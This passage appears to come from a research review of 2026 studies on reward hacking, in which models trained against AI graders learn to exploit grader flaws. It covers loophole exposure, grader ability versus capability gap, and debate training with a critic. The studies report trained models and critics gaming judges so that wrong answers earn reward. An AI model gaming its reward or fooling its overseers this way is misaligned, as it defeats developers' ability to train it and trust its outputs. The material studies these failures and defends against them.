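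A flaw in the grader matters only if the model produces answers that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) therefore measured, before training, how often a model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the grader accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates *exposure*. For example, if 2% of a model's answers are of one kind and the grader accepts 60% of those, 1.2% of all answers are worthless answers of that kind that earn a reward. If another kind makes up 1% of answers and the grader accepts 90% of those, the figure is only 0.9%. The model should therefore learn to exploit the first kind sooner, even though the grader is better at catching it.

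The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the flaw that the grader accepted most often. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and the model exploited another.

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the grader accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets a training signal of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of those gets about 0.5. A wrong answer that the grader accepts on a hard problem, where it accepts few others, therefore changes the model much more than one it accepts on an easy problem.

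The starting model in this experiment almost never produced these answers by itself (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them more often. Without this extra training, the model didn't learn to exploit the grader within 300 training steps. The results are good evidence about which flaw a model will learn to exploit first, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

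### The grader's ability and its lead over the model

A developer who wants to prevent this could choose a grader that is better at judging, or one that is far more capable than the model being trained. These usually go together, so Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate their effects. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. The graders saw no answer key and did not change during training. The 12 pairings of model and grader included some with different graders but similar gaps in ability.

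Wang measured a grader's ability by its AUC at the start of training. The gap was the log-odds of that AUC minus the log-odds of the trained model's accuracy. The table shows some of the pairings. "Late" means steps 101 to 150, and accuracy is measured on problems the model had not trained on.

| Grader | Trained model | Grader's AUC | Wrong answers accepted: start → late | Model's accuracy: start → step 150 |
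|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

Every grader accepted far more wrong answers late in training than at the start. None of the 12 pairings clearly improved the trained model's accuracy. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the graders were at least part of the reason it hadn't improved. The 0.5B model made no clear gain even with the key, but it ended at 32% accuracy, so the short training doesn't explain its fall to 9% under the weakest grader.

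Wang measured how much each grader was fooled during training by dividing the rise in its acceptance rate for wrong answers by the largest possible rise. For example, a grader whose rate goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Late in training, graders with a higher AUC tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The score's correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be due to chance.

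The speed of hacking is also evidence against the gap as the main cause. The gap was larger between the 0.5B model and the 3B grader (2.40) than between the 1.5B model and the 7B grader (1.49). If a larger gap protected the grader, the 3B grader's score should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 as the 7B grader's, but it reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

This evidence favours the grader's own ability as the explanation, but not decisively. With 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations for either the depth or the speed of hacking. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and the graders gave one-word verdicts without reasoning. Only one grader was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The study therefore provides little evidence about graders that oversee much more capable models.

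A grader's accuracy on a fixed test is not always a reliable measure of its ability. Lyu and colleagues compared a grader that was 97.9% accurate with one that was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate grader in all three training runs and the less accurate grader in one. The more accurate grader was more likely to accept the particular worthless answers the model produced.

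Changing the training method may also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training with a weaker judge and an extra penalty produced the same result as training with a stronger judge without it.

### Training with a critic

Another defence is to train an opposing critic along with the model. Judges can benefit from hearing a critic even without training, but here the critic also has to keep up as the model learns what the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a model on another model's scores.

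Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote a short critique for the judge to read before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version rewarded the solver according to the answer key, to give an approximate upper limit on performance.

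The researchers measured the judge's performance by comparing its verdicts with the answer key using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judging and 0 for judging no better than chance. In the baseline, the model's reward rose while this coefficient and the model's accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

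| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only 2 percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy declines soon after the peak is risky even if the peak is high.

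Part of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A baseline run with the same slowdown would show how much the critic contributed.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it won on almost every problem, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think debate training leads to hacking of the judge unless something restrains the players. They cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Wells and colleagues' model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which led Wells's team to restrict its reasoning.

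Hacking happened faster when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. A single critique also protected the weakened judge less well than it had protected the normal one. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the players' instructions mattered. They told the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with ordinary instructions. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions received more reward when the solver lost, so training made them as adversarial as critics instructed to attack. The reward therefore had more influence than the instructions on whether a player became the judge's adversary. Kenton and colleagues call this a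 mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to change than one that had only been prompted to do so.

A program could check the answers to all these problems, so the researchers could see when the judge was failing. They expect judges to find it harder to detect persuasive but wrong arguments on subjective questions, where developers have no answer key to use instead of a judge.
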